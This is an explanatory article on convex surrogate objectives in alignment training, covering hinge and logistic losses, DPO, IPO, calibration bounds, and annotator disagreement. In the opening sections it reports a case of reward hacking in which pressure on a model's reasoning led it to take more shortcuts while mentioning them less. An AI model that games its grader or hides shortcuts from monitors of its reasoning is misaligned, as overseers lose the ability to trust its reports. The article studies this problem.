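# Convex surrogate objectives in alignment training and the behavior they reward

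## What is a surrogate objective, and in what sense is it convex?

In machine learning, a surrogate objective is a quantity that training optimizes in place of the target objective, which is what the designers care about. The target may be a count of mistakes or a loose property such as writing the way people write, and often no training procedure can optimize it directly. Alignment training, the stage at which developers adjust a language model to behave as they want, relies largely on surrogates. Many of these are convex, a mathematical property that makes a function easy to minimize. A convex surrogate can still have its minimum somewhere other than where the target is best met, and a model that reaches that minimum will behave in ways nobody intended.

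Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from October 2026. Google wanted to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces on its way to an answer. The concern was reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high grade without doing the task. Google analyzed a small existing training run that fed into no production model. During the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

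The target was honest work on the task, but the surrogate was a grade that depended partly on the model's written reasoning. A model can improve such a grade either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. This surrogate was not convex, but the problem is general, because training improves the surrogate in any available way, whether or not that also improves the target. With convex surrogates, the mathematics is simple enough that one can often work out beforehand what behavior training will produce.

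### A slope in place of a step

Suppose a model scores two answers to the same question, one better than the other. The margin is the better answer's score minus the worse one's, so a positive margin means the model ranked them correctly. The obvious measure of failure is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong ranking and 0 for a right one. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, treat this loss as the true objective of training on human preferences and point out that the standard methods all minimize a different objective.

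Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how steeply the loss would change if each weight (an adjustable number inside the network) moved a little, then moves every weight a short way downhill. This doesn't work with the 0–1 loss because the gradient of the classification error is zero almost everywhere, as Roger Grosse's teaching notes point out (Grosse, *Lecture 1, Part 3*). If a small adjustment raises the margin from −0.30 to −0.29, for example, the ranking is still wrong and the loss is still 1. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006), the standard statistical treatment of surrogates, notes that minimizing the error count is computationally intractable for many classes of functions, whatever the method.

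Two replacements dominate. The hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − margin)

and falls in a straight line until the margin reaches 1, after which it is flat. The logistic loss is

log(1 + exp(−margin))

and keeps falling, ever more slowly, however large the margin grows. A few values show the difference.

| Margin | 0–1 loss | Hinge loss | Hinge slope | Logistic loss | Logistic slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
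| −2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 2.13 | −0.88 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.97 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.47 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | −0.007 |

Both surrogates have a slope that gradient descent can follow wherever the ranking is wrong. They also have a slope at a margin of 0.5, where the ranking is already right and the 0–1 loss is zero. The surrogates therefore smooth the step in the 0–1 loss and also favor wide margins, which the 0–1 loss does not.

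Another reason to trust these surrogates is that they bound the error rate. The hinge loss is never below the step, and neither is the logistic loss after division by log 2, so the average of either loss is at least as large as the error rate. If the average hinge loss is 0.1, for example, the model misranks at most a tenth of the pairs. This bound doesn't guarantee that minimizing the surrogate also minimizes the error rate, which is a separate property that statisticians call calibration.

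### Convex in the score, not in the weights

Pick two points on the graph of a function and stretch a string between them. If the graph never rises above the string, wherever the two points lie, the function is convex. A bowl is convex, a straight line only just, and a range of hills is not. In symbols, for any two inputs a and b and any fraction t between 0 and 1,

f(t·a + (1 − t)·b) ≤ t·f(a) + (1 − t)·f(b).

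The 0–1 loss is not convex. A straight line from its value of 1 at margin −1 to its value of 0 at margin +1 passes through 0.75 at margin −0.5, which is below the loss of 1 there. The hinge and logistic losses are convex. Convexity is useful in practice because any low point of a convex function is as low as the function goes, so a downhill search can't get stuck in a minor dip.

The surrogate loss is convex as a function of the margin, but it is not always convex in the weights. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the score is linear in the weights, as in classical logistic regression, the average loss is convex in them too, so the methods of convex optimization apply. In a neural network the score is not linear in the weights, because each layer multiplies the output of the one before. In the smallest case, the margin is the product of two weights. When both weights are 1 or both are −1,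 the margin is 1 and the hinge loss is 0. Halfway between those points, both weights are 0 and the loss is 1, whereas a convex function could be no higher than 0 there.

In 2006, Bartlett and colleagues wrote that convex methods had largely displaced "earlier nonconvex methods, such as neural networks". Neural networks have since become popular again and are now trained with convex losses, but without the guarantee that made those losses attractive. Training a language model on a convex loss is not a convex problem, so a poor result may come from where the optimizer stopped rather than from where the loss has its minimum.

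### From preference pairs to a trained model

Most alignment data consists of preference pairs. A model writes two responses to a prompt x, and a person (or another model) picks the better one. We call the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻.

To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward r and sets

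P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). In words, the larger the gap in reward, the more reliably people pick the better response. Equal rewards mean a coin toss, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

The assumption is strong because it requires reward gaps to add up. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model requires them to prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three figures, even though the ordering is consistent. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences depart from this additive pattern and prove that a larger network does not remove the resulting error.

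A reward model is a network that learns r from the pairs. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual recipe, developers start from the language model itself, add a layer that outputs a single number, and minimize the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

This trains the network to score the preferred response above the rejected one. It is the logistic loss again, with the gap in reward as the margin. Whether it is a surrogate depends on the goal. If the goal is to rank responses correctly, the loss is a surrogate for the step function. If the goal is to estimate the probability that a person will prefer one response, and Bradley–Terry holds, the loss is the ordinary statistical measure of fit and not a surrogate.

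Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model against the reward model. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, written π, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability toward those that score well. A second term keeps the policy near a reference model, π_ref, normally the same model as it was before this stage:

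maximize [average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Put plainly, the policy should earn as much reward as it can, minus a charge for moving away from where it started, and the number β sets the rate of the charge. The charge itself is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

which measures how much more probable the policy makes its own responses than the reference model did. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses and the policy moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. Swap the roles of the two models and it is 0.51. The KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the strict sense, and it matters which model comes first.

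Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper, and Rafailov and colleagues turn that solution around so that it expresses the reward through the policy: r(x, y) equals β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss,

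−log σ(β·log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β·log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]),

which falls as the policy raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the starting line. The margin moves slowly. With β at 0.1, a policy that doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one has a margin of only 0.14. To reach a margin of 1 it must change the ratio between the two by a factor of about 22,000.

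*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that other convex curves can replace the logistic curve in this formula. The hinge loss gives the core of a method called SLiC, and the squared loss (margin − 1)² gives one called IPO.

### Three substitutions

Hinge and logistic losses replace a step function with a sloped one. Developers use them when the target is a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a model ranks two responses correctly or refuses a harmful request.

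The KL penalty is a surrogate objective. Developers use it to keep a model writing like a person and to stop it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, but it measures only how far the model has diverged from an earlier one. The penalty is convex in the policy's probabilities, so an equal blend of two policies never diverges from the earlier model by more than the average of their two divergences.

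Other surrogates replace a count or a quality with a size. To study the inside of language models, researchers train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The goal is to keep the number of active features, called L0, small. Like the 0–1 loss, L0 is flat except for a jump at zero, so training often penalizes L1, the sum of the features' absolute values. For the list 3, 0, 0.5, L0 is 2 and L1 is 3.5. Shrinking the last entry to 0.1 lowers L1 to 3.1 but leaves L0 at 2. Response length is a similar surrogate when developers treat it as a sign of quality or effort. A term proportional to length is linear in the number of words, and therefore trivially convex.

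### Telling the surrogate apart from other causes

A model's bad behavior after training may come from the surrogate, the data, or a wrongly chosen target. The surrogate is the cause when its optimum differs from the target's even with flawless data. The data is the cause when labelers make mistakes or share a bias, or when a reward model trained on their labels gives high scores to bad responses. Even a procedure that could minimize the 0–1 loss directly would have the same problem. And if the designers chose rater approval as the target when they wanted truth, training will produce the wrong model even with a perfect surrogate and perfectly recorded approval.

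One can separate these causes by changing the surrogate and holding everything else fixed. Bartlett and colleagues isolate the surrogate's effect in theory. They list three sources of error in classification (too little data, too limited a class of functions, and the surrogate), then assume unlimited data and every possible function, so that any remaining error comes from the surrogate. In practice, one trains again from the same starting model on the same data with a different loss. If the behavior changes, the surrogate contributed to it. If the behavior persists, the data or the target is a more likely cause, but the surrogate isn't ruled out, since both surrogates may share a flaw.

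Google made a comparison of this kind for its small training run. In a similar run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The comparison does not show whether the 26% rise in signs of hacking would have happened anyway. Reinforcement learning applies many pressures at once, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for measuring which of them make a given trait more common.

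Preference losses are easier to compare, but the comparison can still mislead. Tang and colleagues varied the convex function in a controlled setting and found that the losses reached similar trade-offs between performance and closeness to the reference model, but at different values of β. Comparing them at a single β would have made a difference in regularization strength look like an effect of the loss's shape. Mohri and Zhong found larger differences when training Qwen2.5-7B. DPO reached a set margin on 58.0% of test pairs, and SimPO, which adds a fixed margin to the loss, reached it on 63.0%. Their own variant, which requires a wider margin the more two responses differ in meaning, reached it on 72.3%. But SimPO also drops the reference model, so its result reflects two changes, and losses designed to widen margins should be expected to do well on this measure. Their variant's 58.5% win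 rate in head-to-head comparisons of generated text is better evidence that the loss's shape mattered, though the effect is much smaller.

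## When does lowering the surrogate also lower the error it stands for?

Suppose a developer tests two reward models on the same ten preference pairs. Model A ranks nine correctly, each with a margin of 1, and gets the tenth wrong by 20. Model B ranks six correctly, each with a margin of 1, and gets the other four wrong by 0.5 each.

| Model | Error rate | Average hinge loss | Average logistic loss |
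|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2.1 | 2.28 |
| B | 40% | 0.6 | 0.58 |

Both surrogates are lower for model B, even though it makes four times as many mistakes. They weigh mistakes by size, while the error rate only counts them, so A's one bad miss adds more to them than B's four near misses. With any convex loss that slopes downward at a margin of 0, one large enough miss outweighs any given number of small ones, because the loss rises at least as steeply to the left of 0 as it does at 0.

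The conflict disappears if the developer can train a third model that ranks all ten pairs correctly with a margin of 1. That model's hinge loss and error rate are both 0, the lowest possible value of each. The classical theory of surrogates covers this case, in which the best conceivable predictor is available.

### Which convex losses are calibrated

Take a single pair of responses on which annotators disagree, and let η be the share who prefer the first. A predictor gives the first response a margin m over the second, which is negative if it favors the second. Under a loss φ, the predictor's expected loss is

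η·φ(m) + (1 − η)·φ(−m).

The error rate is lowest when m is positive for η above one half and negative for η below it. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) calls a loss calibrated if the m with the lowest expected loss always has the correct sign.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at a margin of 0 and has a negative slope there. This condition works because the expected loss has slope (2η − 1)·φ′(0) at m = 0. If 70% of annotators prefer the first response (η = 0.7), the slope is 0.4·φ′(0), which is negative. Since the expected loss is convex and falling at m = 0, its minimum must lie at a positive m. The hinge loss has slope −1 at 0 and the logistic loss has slope −0.5, so both are calibrated.

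A loss can fail this test even if it looks more faithful to the target. For example, max(0, −m) is zero for every correct ranking but has a kink at 0. With 70% agreement, its expected value is 0.3m for positive m and 0.7|m| for negative m, so the minimum is a tie at m = 0. The hinge loss is calibrated because its kink is at 1 instead, so it also penalizes correct rankings with m below 1.

The hinge loss is lowest at m = 1 whether the majority is 51% or 99%, while the logistic loss is lowest at log(η/(1 − η)), which is 0.85 for a 70% majority. The size of the majority can therefore be calculated from the logistic minimum but not from the hinge minimum. The hinge loss is more tightly linked to the error rate. With 70% agreement its lowest value is 0.6, and any model that ranks the pair wrongly has a loss of at least 1. The difference of 0.4 is exactly the accuracy lost by ranking the pair as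 the 30% do instead of the 70%.

Calibrated surrogates also work for targets other than ranking. Rayan and Tewari use them to train a component that decides which parts of a text a model should pass to a stronger but more expensive expert. The true loss jumps whenever the decision flips, so they replace it with a convex surrogate, weighted by the loss from each choice. They prove that minimizing this surrogate also minimizes the true loss, but they note that this requires infinite data and a search over all possible functions.

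### The guarantee for DPO

Real training stops short of the minimum, so a developer also needs to know how much error a given shortfall can hide. Wills and colleagues answer this for DPO with the inequality

P* − P(f) ≤ √2 · √(L(f) − L*).

Here L(f) is the logistic loss of a predictor f, and P(f) is its accuracy. For a DPO policy, accuracy is how often training raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other response's, with half credit if the ratio of the two probabilities stayed the same. Both probabilities can fall while the ratio rises. P* and L* are the highest accuracy and the lowest loss any predictor could achieve.

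The proof treats a margin m as a forecast, q = σ(m), of the share of annotators who prefer the first response. On a single pair, the excess loss equals the KL divergence between the true share η and q. By Pinsker's inequality, the gap between η and q is at most the square root of half that divergence. If the ranking is wrong, η and q lie on opposite sides of one half, and accuracy falls by at most twice the gap. These steps give the bound for one pair, and it still holds when averaged over many pairs.

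Because of the square root, a small excess loss permits a large error. An excess of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 14 percentage points, and the excess must be no more than 0.00005 to guarantee a shortfall of at most 1 point. The bound can be nearly tight. Suppose 70% of annotators agree on every pair and a model very slightly favors the wrong option each time. Its loss is about 0.693, against a minimum of 0.611. The bound then permits a shortfall of 41 points, and the actual shortfall is 40, since the model is right 30% of the time instead of 70%.

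In practice nobody knows the minimum loss L*, because it depends on how much the annotators disagree. A loss of 0.65 might be close to L* for one dataset and far above it for another.

The more serious limitation is that L* is the lowest loss possible for an unrestricted predictor, which can assign any margin to any pair. A reward model or a DPO policy must derive every margin from one score per response, and it computes those scores with a network of limited size. If these restrictions keep the loss well above L*, the guarantee is weak however well training goes. For models A and B, where the labels are certain, L* is 0 and the bound on the error is above 100% for both.

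### Models that cannot tell two responses apart

Mohri and Zhong instead compare a trained model with the best model in its class. They seek a function Γ such that if a model's surrogate loss exceeds the best in its class by t, its error rate exceeds the best in its class by at most Γ(t). The guarantee includes a correction for classes such as the pair A and B, in which no single model is best on every example. Their Theorem 4.3 shows that for certain classes Γ must be at least 1 everywhere, which makes the guarantee trivial because error rates never exceed 1.

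The theorem assumes that, for any pair of responses, some model in the class ranks them correctly, and that some model in the class scores everything 0. It also assumes that, for any ε > 0, there are two different responses whose scores differ by at most ε under every model in the class. Mohri and Zhong have near-synonyms in mind for such pairs.

For the proof, suppose the data consist of one such pair and every annotator prefers the second response. Some model in the class ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest error is 0, and with only one pair the correction is also 0. The all-zero model ties the two responses, and because Mohri and Zhong count a tie as a vote for the first response, its error is 100%. Its logistic loss is 0.693. No model in the class can achieve a margin above ε, so if ε is 0.01, the best loss in the class is at least 0.688. The all-zero model is therefore within 0.005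 of the best loss despite its 100% error. As ε shrinks, the difference in loss approaches 0, so even Γ(0) must be at least 1.

The result doesn't depend on counting ties as errors. The class can rank any pair either way, so it contains a model that ranks this pair wrongly by no more than 0.01. That model's loss is within 0.02 of the best, and its error is 100% however ties are counted.

The assumption about inseparable responses matters more. A network whose scores can grow without limit has no inseparable pair, because scaling up the scores of any model that ranks two responses correctly widens the gap between them. Mohri and Zhong also prove that if the data are finite, the labels are consistent and some model ranks every pair correctly, scaling up the scores makes the DPO loss a reliable guide to the ranking error. The negative theorem therefore applies to networks with bounded scores.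 Even for those networks, the harm depends on how common inseparable pairs are. If they make up 3% of the data, misranking all of them adds 3 percentage points to the error rate, and users will seldom care which of two nearly synonymous responses they get.

Driving the logistic loss to zero must also drive the ranking error to zero, because the loss bounds the error rate from above. Mohri and Zhong also write that minimizing the surrogate "to zero" can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, but their proof does not show this. In their example the loss never falls below 0.688, about the same as for a coin toss, so anyone who checked it would know that the model had learned almost nothing.

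For the same reason, the theorem does not contradict the DPO bound. An unrestricted predictor could bring the loss on this pair to 0. The all-zero model's loss exceeds that by 0.693, and at that excess the DPO bound permits an error of 100%. The theorem instead measures the excess over the best model in the class, and that model is itself poor.

The guarantee is restored if every model in the class must separate every pair by at least γ. A model that ranks a pair wrongly is then wrong by at least γ, so its loss is clearly higher than that of a model that is right by γ. For the logistic loss, with γ measured on the scale of the DPO margin, the excess error is at most the excess loss divided by γ. An excess loss of 0.05 therefore allows at most 5 percentage points of extra error when γ = 1, but when γ = 0.01 the bound exceeds 100 points and rules nothing out.

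Neural networks can't usually meet such a requirement. If a gradual change in the prompt reverses which response is better, a continuous score difference must pass through 0. Mohri and Zhong therefore move the margin into the loss, replacing φ(m) with φ(m − γ), which penalizes narrow margins without forbidding them. The resulting guarantee has an extra term for margins that the models cannot reach. For the inseparable pair above, with γ = 1, that term alone is 0.99, so the softer version does not solve the case that motivated it. It helps when models can separate the responses but the unmodified loss does too little to make them do so. Their DPO variant, SA-DPO, follows from this analysis.

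### Noisy labels

Random labeling mistakes would not matter with an unrestricted predictor. If annotators click the wrong button 10% of the time, most labels still favor the better response, and a calibrated loss still has its minimum on the correct side. But Long and Servedio proved in 2008 that when the predictor must come from a restricted class, random noise can make a wide family of convex losses fail. For any noise rate between zero and one half, there are data that a simple model could classify perfectly, yet minimizing the convex loss on noisy labels yields a model no better than chance.

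A small example in the style of theirs shows how this happens. A response's score is a weighted sum of two features. In one pair of responses, the better one leads by 1 on the first feature and ties on the second. In two other pairs, it leads by 0.01 on the first and trails by 0.01 on the second. In the last pair, it leads by 0.01 on the first and 0.05 on the second. A model that uses only the first feature ranks all four pairs correctly.

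If 10% of the labels are reversed at random, minimizing the logistic loss with unlimited data gives a weight of about 2.3 on the first feature and 19 on the second, and the model now ranks two of the four pairs wrongly. Clear margins on the last three pairs would require a very large weight on the first feature, but that weight would produce an extremely large loss for each reversed label on the first pair. The model that uses only the first feature would still have a lower 0–1 loss, because a reversed label adds the same amount to that loss however large the margin. As with models A and B, minimizing the logistic loss results in several small misses rather than a few large ones.

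### Preferences that no single score can represent

A larger network can remove some restrictions, but not the restriction to one score per response. To measure the damage, Wills and colleagues work with log-odds. Let f(y₁, y₂) be the logarithm of η/(1 − η), where η is the share of annotators who prefer y₁ to y₂. For three responses, they define the curl as

f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁).

If the log-odds are differences between scores, each score is added once and subtracted once, so the curl is 0. Triangle-curl is the average squared curl over randomly drawn triples. It is 0 exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

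Some curl raises the logistic loss without reducing accuracy. In the earlier example, 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer A to C. The log-odds around the triangle are 1, 1 and −1, so the curl is 1. The best-fitting scores predict 66%, 66% and 80%. These predictions are all off, which raises the loss, but they are all above 50%, so the scores still rank every pair correctly.

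A cycle of preferences is worse. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73.1% of the time, so all three log-odds are 1 and the curl is 3. If the three comparisons are equally common, the accuracies are as follows.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scores that minimize the logistic loss | 50.0% |
| Best strict ranking | 57.7% |
| Unrestricted predictor | 73.1% |

The ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on two pairs and disagrees on the third, and the average of 73.1%, 73.1% and 26.9% is 57.7%. Minimizing the logistic loss does not produce this ranking. The score differences around a triangle sum to zero, so a margin of t in the right direction on each of the two correct pairs means a margin of 2t in the wrong direction on the third. For small t, the third pair raises the loss by as much as the other two lower it, and for larger t it raises the loss by more. The loss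 is therefore lowest when all three scores are equal, which receives only the half credit for ties.

Of the 23.1 points lost, 15.4 come from using a single score, and no choice of loss function could recover them. The other 7.7 come from the surrogate.

Wills and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently large network, the excess logistic loss remaining at the best fit is at most triangle-curl divided by 24. In this example triangle-curl is 2, because three independent draws give three different responses only two times in nine. The excess is therefore at most 0.083. Its actual value, computed over the same kind of random draws, is 0.074.

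The tie also breaks if the developer collects slightly fewer comparisons of one pair than of the others. Slightly fewer comparisons of C with A make the fitted order A, B, C, while slightly fewer of A with B make it B, C, A. The scores then reflect a data collection decision that nobody meant as a judgment of quality.

Minimizing a convex loss probably doesn't always give the best order of responses, because finding the order that violates the fewest majority preferences is NP-hard. No known method solves an NP-hard problem efficiently in every case, and computer scientists believe none exists. A loss that is convex in the scores is easy to minimize over a list of responses, so if its minimum always gave the best order, minimizing it would be such a method.

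Researchers studied this problem in search engines long before language models. In 2010, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan showed in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* that many common surrogates for ranking are inconsistent, meaning that minimizing them does not reliably minimize the ranking error, even with unlimited data. They were surprised to find this even when there was little noise. In later work, they blamed unrealistic assumptions about the available data and proposed combining people's preferences before fitting a ranking to them.

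### Annotators who disagree

Annotators who are each consistent can still produce a cycle together. If a third of them rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Milder disagreement also violates the Bradley–Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that the pooled preferences of different Bradley–Terry annotators generally do not fit a Bradley–Terry model. It also shows that, with enough data, DPO orders responses by Borda count, the share of comparisons a response wins against the responses the developer sampled.

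One example isolates the surrogate's effect. Half of the annotators value three responses, A, B and C, at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so B is best on average. B also wins a narrow majority against A, 50.2%, and a clearer one against C. When C makes up 2% of the sample, DPO ranks B above A. At 4%, it ranks A above B, because A beats C more often than B does. Minimizing the 0–1 loss would put B on top in both cases, since that order agrees with every majority.

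DPO loses little accuracy here because the pair it gets wrong is almost evenly split. To see how often real opinions are this sensitive, Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of different political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appeared in the simulated comparisons could change the Borda order, and for 136 it could change the winner.

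Minimizing the 0–1 loss itself, instead of a surrogate, can help when annotators disagree. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) take the average utility across annotators as the target and show that the logistic loss gives too little weight to people with firm preferences. Someone who favors a response by 5 units of utility picks it 99.3% of the time, and someone who favors it by 10 picks it almost always, so the stronger preference barely shows in the data. If individual tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority on each pair agrees with the average, and minimizing the 0–1 loss recovers the correct order, while the logistic loss can remain biased. Calibration does not prevent this bias, because the usual argument for it requires a class that contains the correct predictor, and no single score fits the mixed preferences.

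Aouad and colleagues tested the idea with 200 simulated people, whose preferences GPT-4o-mini supplied based on real survey answers. They replaced the logistic loss with a smooth, nonconvex approximation of the step and made it steeper during training. Disagreement with the population's average preference fell from about 13% of pairs to under 8%, even though the simulated preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. Because the data and the scoring model were the same, this is good evidence that the shape of the loss matters. The evidence is weaker for real people, and the experiment stopped at the reward model, so it did not test how much a language model's responses would improve.

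Other failures would occur with any loss. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer one response by 1 and 30% prefer the other by 10. The first response wins 51% of comparisons, although the second has an average utility 2.3 higher. Aouad and colleagues use an example of this kind against the logistic loss, but minimizing the 0–1 loss also selects the first response, because the comparisons don't record how strongly each annotator prefers a response.

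Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, quantify this limit. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number k sets how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. If each annotator supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2 for large k. At k = 10, a method can therefore guarantee at most about a fifth of the best achievable average utility. To prove this, they construct a case in which a small minority cares greatly about one response and a majority slightly prefers all the others. The two groups are balanced so that every comparison comes out even, and the comparisons therefore don't reveal which response the minority cares about.

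RLHF and DPO do worse than this limit. Their distortion is at least about k without a KL constraint, and with one it can grow exponentially in k. In the exponential case, most comparisons involve a popular response that the reference model almost never produces, so the fitted scores are accurate for that response but poor for the two that the policy must choose between. This example requires comparison data that differ greatly from the reference model's output, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF does as badly when the two match. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats on average, attains the best possible guarantee. It uses win rates between responses without reducing them to a single score.

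Knowing more about the annotators also helps. Shirali and colleagues show that if every type of annotator labels every pair, a version of DPO trained only on unanimous pairs recovers the policy that is best on average. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. They obtained unanimous labels by sampling each type's preference repeatedly until all three agreed. Agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a separate reward model. Training only on unanimous pairs discards data, but they prove that with more than three types of annotator, any loss that trains the policy directly and still finds the best one must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

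## What do pairwise preference losses reward besides the right ranking?

Besides the right ranking, convex preference losses reward a wide margin between the preferred and rejected responses. They do not determine how likely the model is to produce either response, though users care about this.

### One number per pair

The DPO and IPO losses depend on the policy only through one margin per pair, m, which is β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. The same is true of the hinge loss that Tang and colleagues use for SLiC, but they leave out one part of the original method. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted the method to human feedback and minimized

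max(0, δ − log π(y⁺) + log π(y⁻)) − λ·log π(y*).

The first term is a hinge on the gap between two log-probabilities, and it is zero once the gap reaches δ. Leaving out a reference model only shifts the point where the hinge goes flat for each pair. The second term, with weight λ, rewards the model for giving a high probability to a target text y*, such as a human-written summary. Only this second term depends on a response's absolute probability.

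### Widen, stop or pull back

Gradient descent widens a pair's margin when the slope of the loss is negative and narrows it when the slope is positive.

| Margin | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (SLiC-HF) | Squared (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0 | +2 |
| 5 | −0.007 | 0 | +8 |

The logistic loss's slope never reaches zero, so DPO keeps widening the margin between the preferred and rejected responses for as long as training lasts. If one response always wins, the optimal margin is infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal policy then never produces the losing response, however strong the KL penalty. Small samples make this case common. If 80% of people prefer a response, three random annotators will all choose it about half the time, and with one label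 per pair every preference looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because its separate reward model, in practice, never reaches the infinite rewards that would minimize its loss on such data.

Once the margin reaches 1, the hinge loss is zero, so the pair has no further effect on the model unless updates for other pairs push the margin back below 1.

IPO pulls the margin back when it passes 1. It was designed to limit the reward for near-certainty. On DPO's log-odds scale, raising a win probability from 98% to 99% counts for 0.70, while raising it from 50% to 51% counts for 0.04. IPO uses the win probability itself, so both improvements count equally. For a single pair where 80% of labels favor one response, IPO's squared loss is lowest at a margin of 0.6 and DPO's logistic loss at 1.4. When 99% favor it, the margins are 0.98 and 4.6.

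The drawback is that IPO penalizes a correct ranking when its margin is too large. Its loss is 16 at a margin of 5 and only 9 at a margin of −2, so a model can lower its loss on a pair by going from clearly right to clearly wrong. Gradient descent on that pair alone would stop at a margin of 1, but a network shares its weights among all pairs, so reducing the loss on one pair can increase it on others.

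### Two models with the same loss

Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.05. Training could lead to either of two policies.

| | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.959 | 0.05 |
| Policy B | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

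Under both policies the preferred response is 40 times as likely as the rejected one, up from twice as likely, so both have a margin of log 20, or about 3, and the same DPO loss. But policy B produces the preferred response four times as often as before, while policy A produces it less than half as often, and 0.109 of probability has moved to responses that nobody judged.

Changing the shape of the loss doesn't help. The hinge loss is zero for both policies. The squared loss is lowest at a smaller gap, but a policy can reach that gap with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.0074 just as well as with larger ones.

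Comparisons covering every response the model could give would remove this freedom. The losses would then fix the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses and, since probabilities sum to 1, each probability as well. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single best policy under a condition of this kind, but real datasets usually contain only a few responses per prompt.

Training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this for GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, trained with DPO on 100 preference pairs. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected ones fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6, so training succeeded by the measure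 DPO optimizes. For a response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), a fall of 61 means that each token became 46% less likely on average. A thousand passes is extreme, but the average for the preferred responses had already fallen by 33 by the hundredth pass.

### Where the probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement, meaning that the probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. Earlier researchers had attributed it to limited model capacity, long responses, conflicts between training examples or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary, because the effect still appeared when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt.

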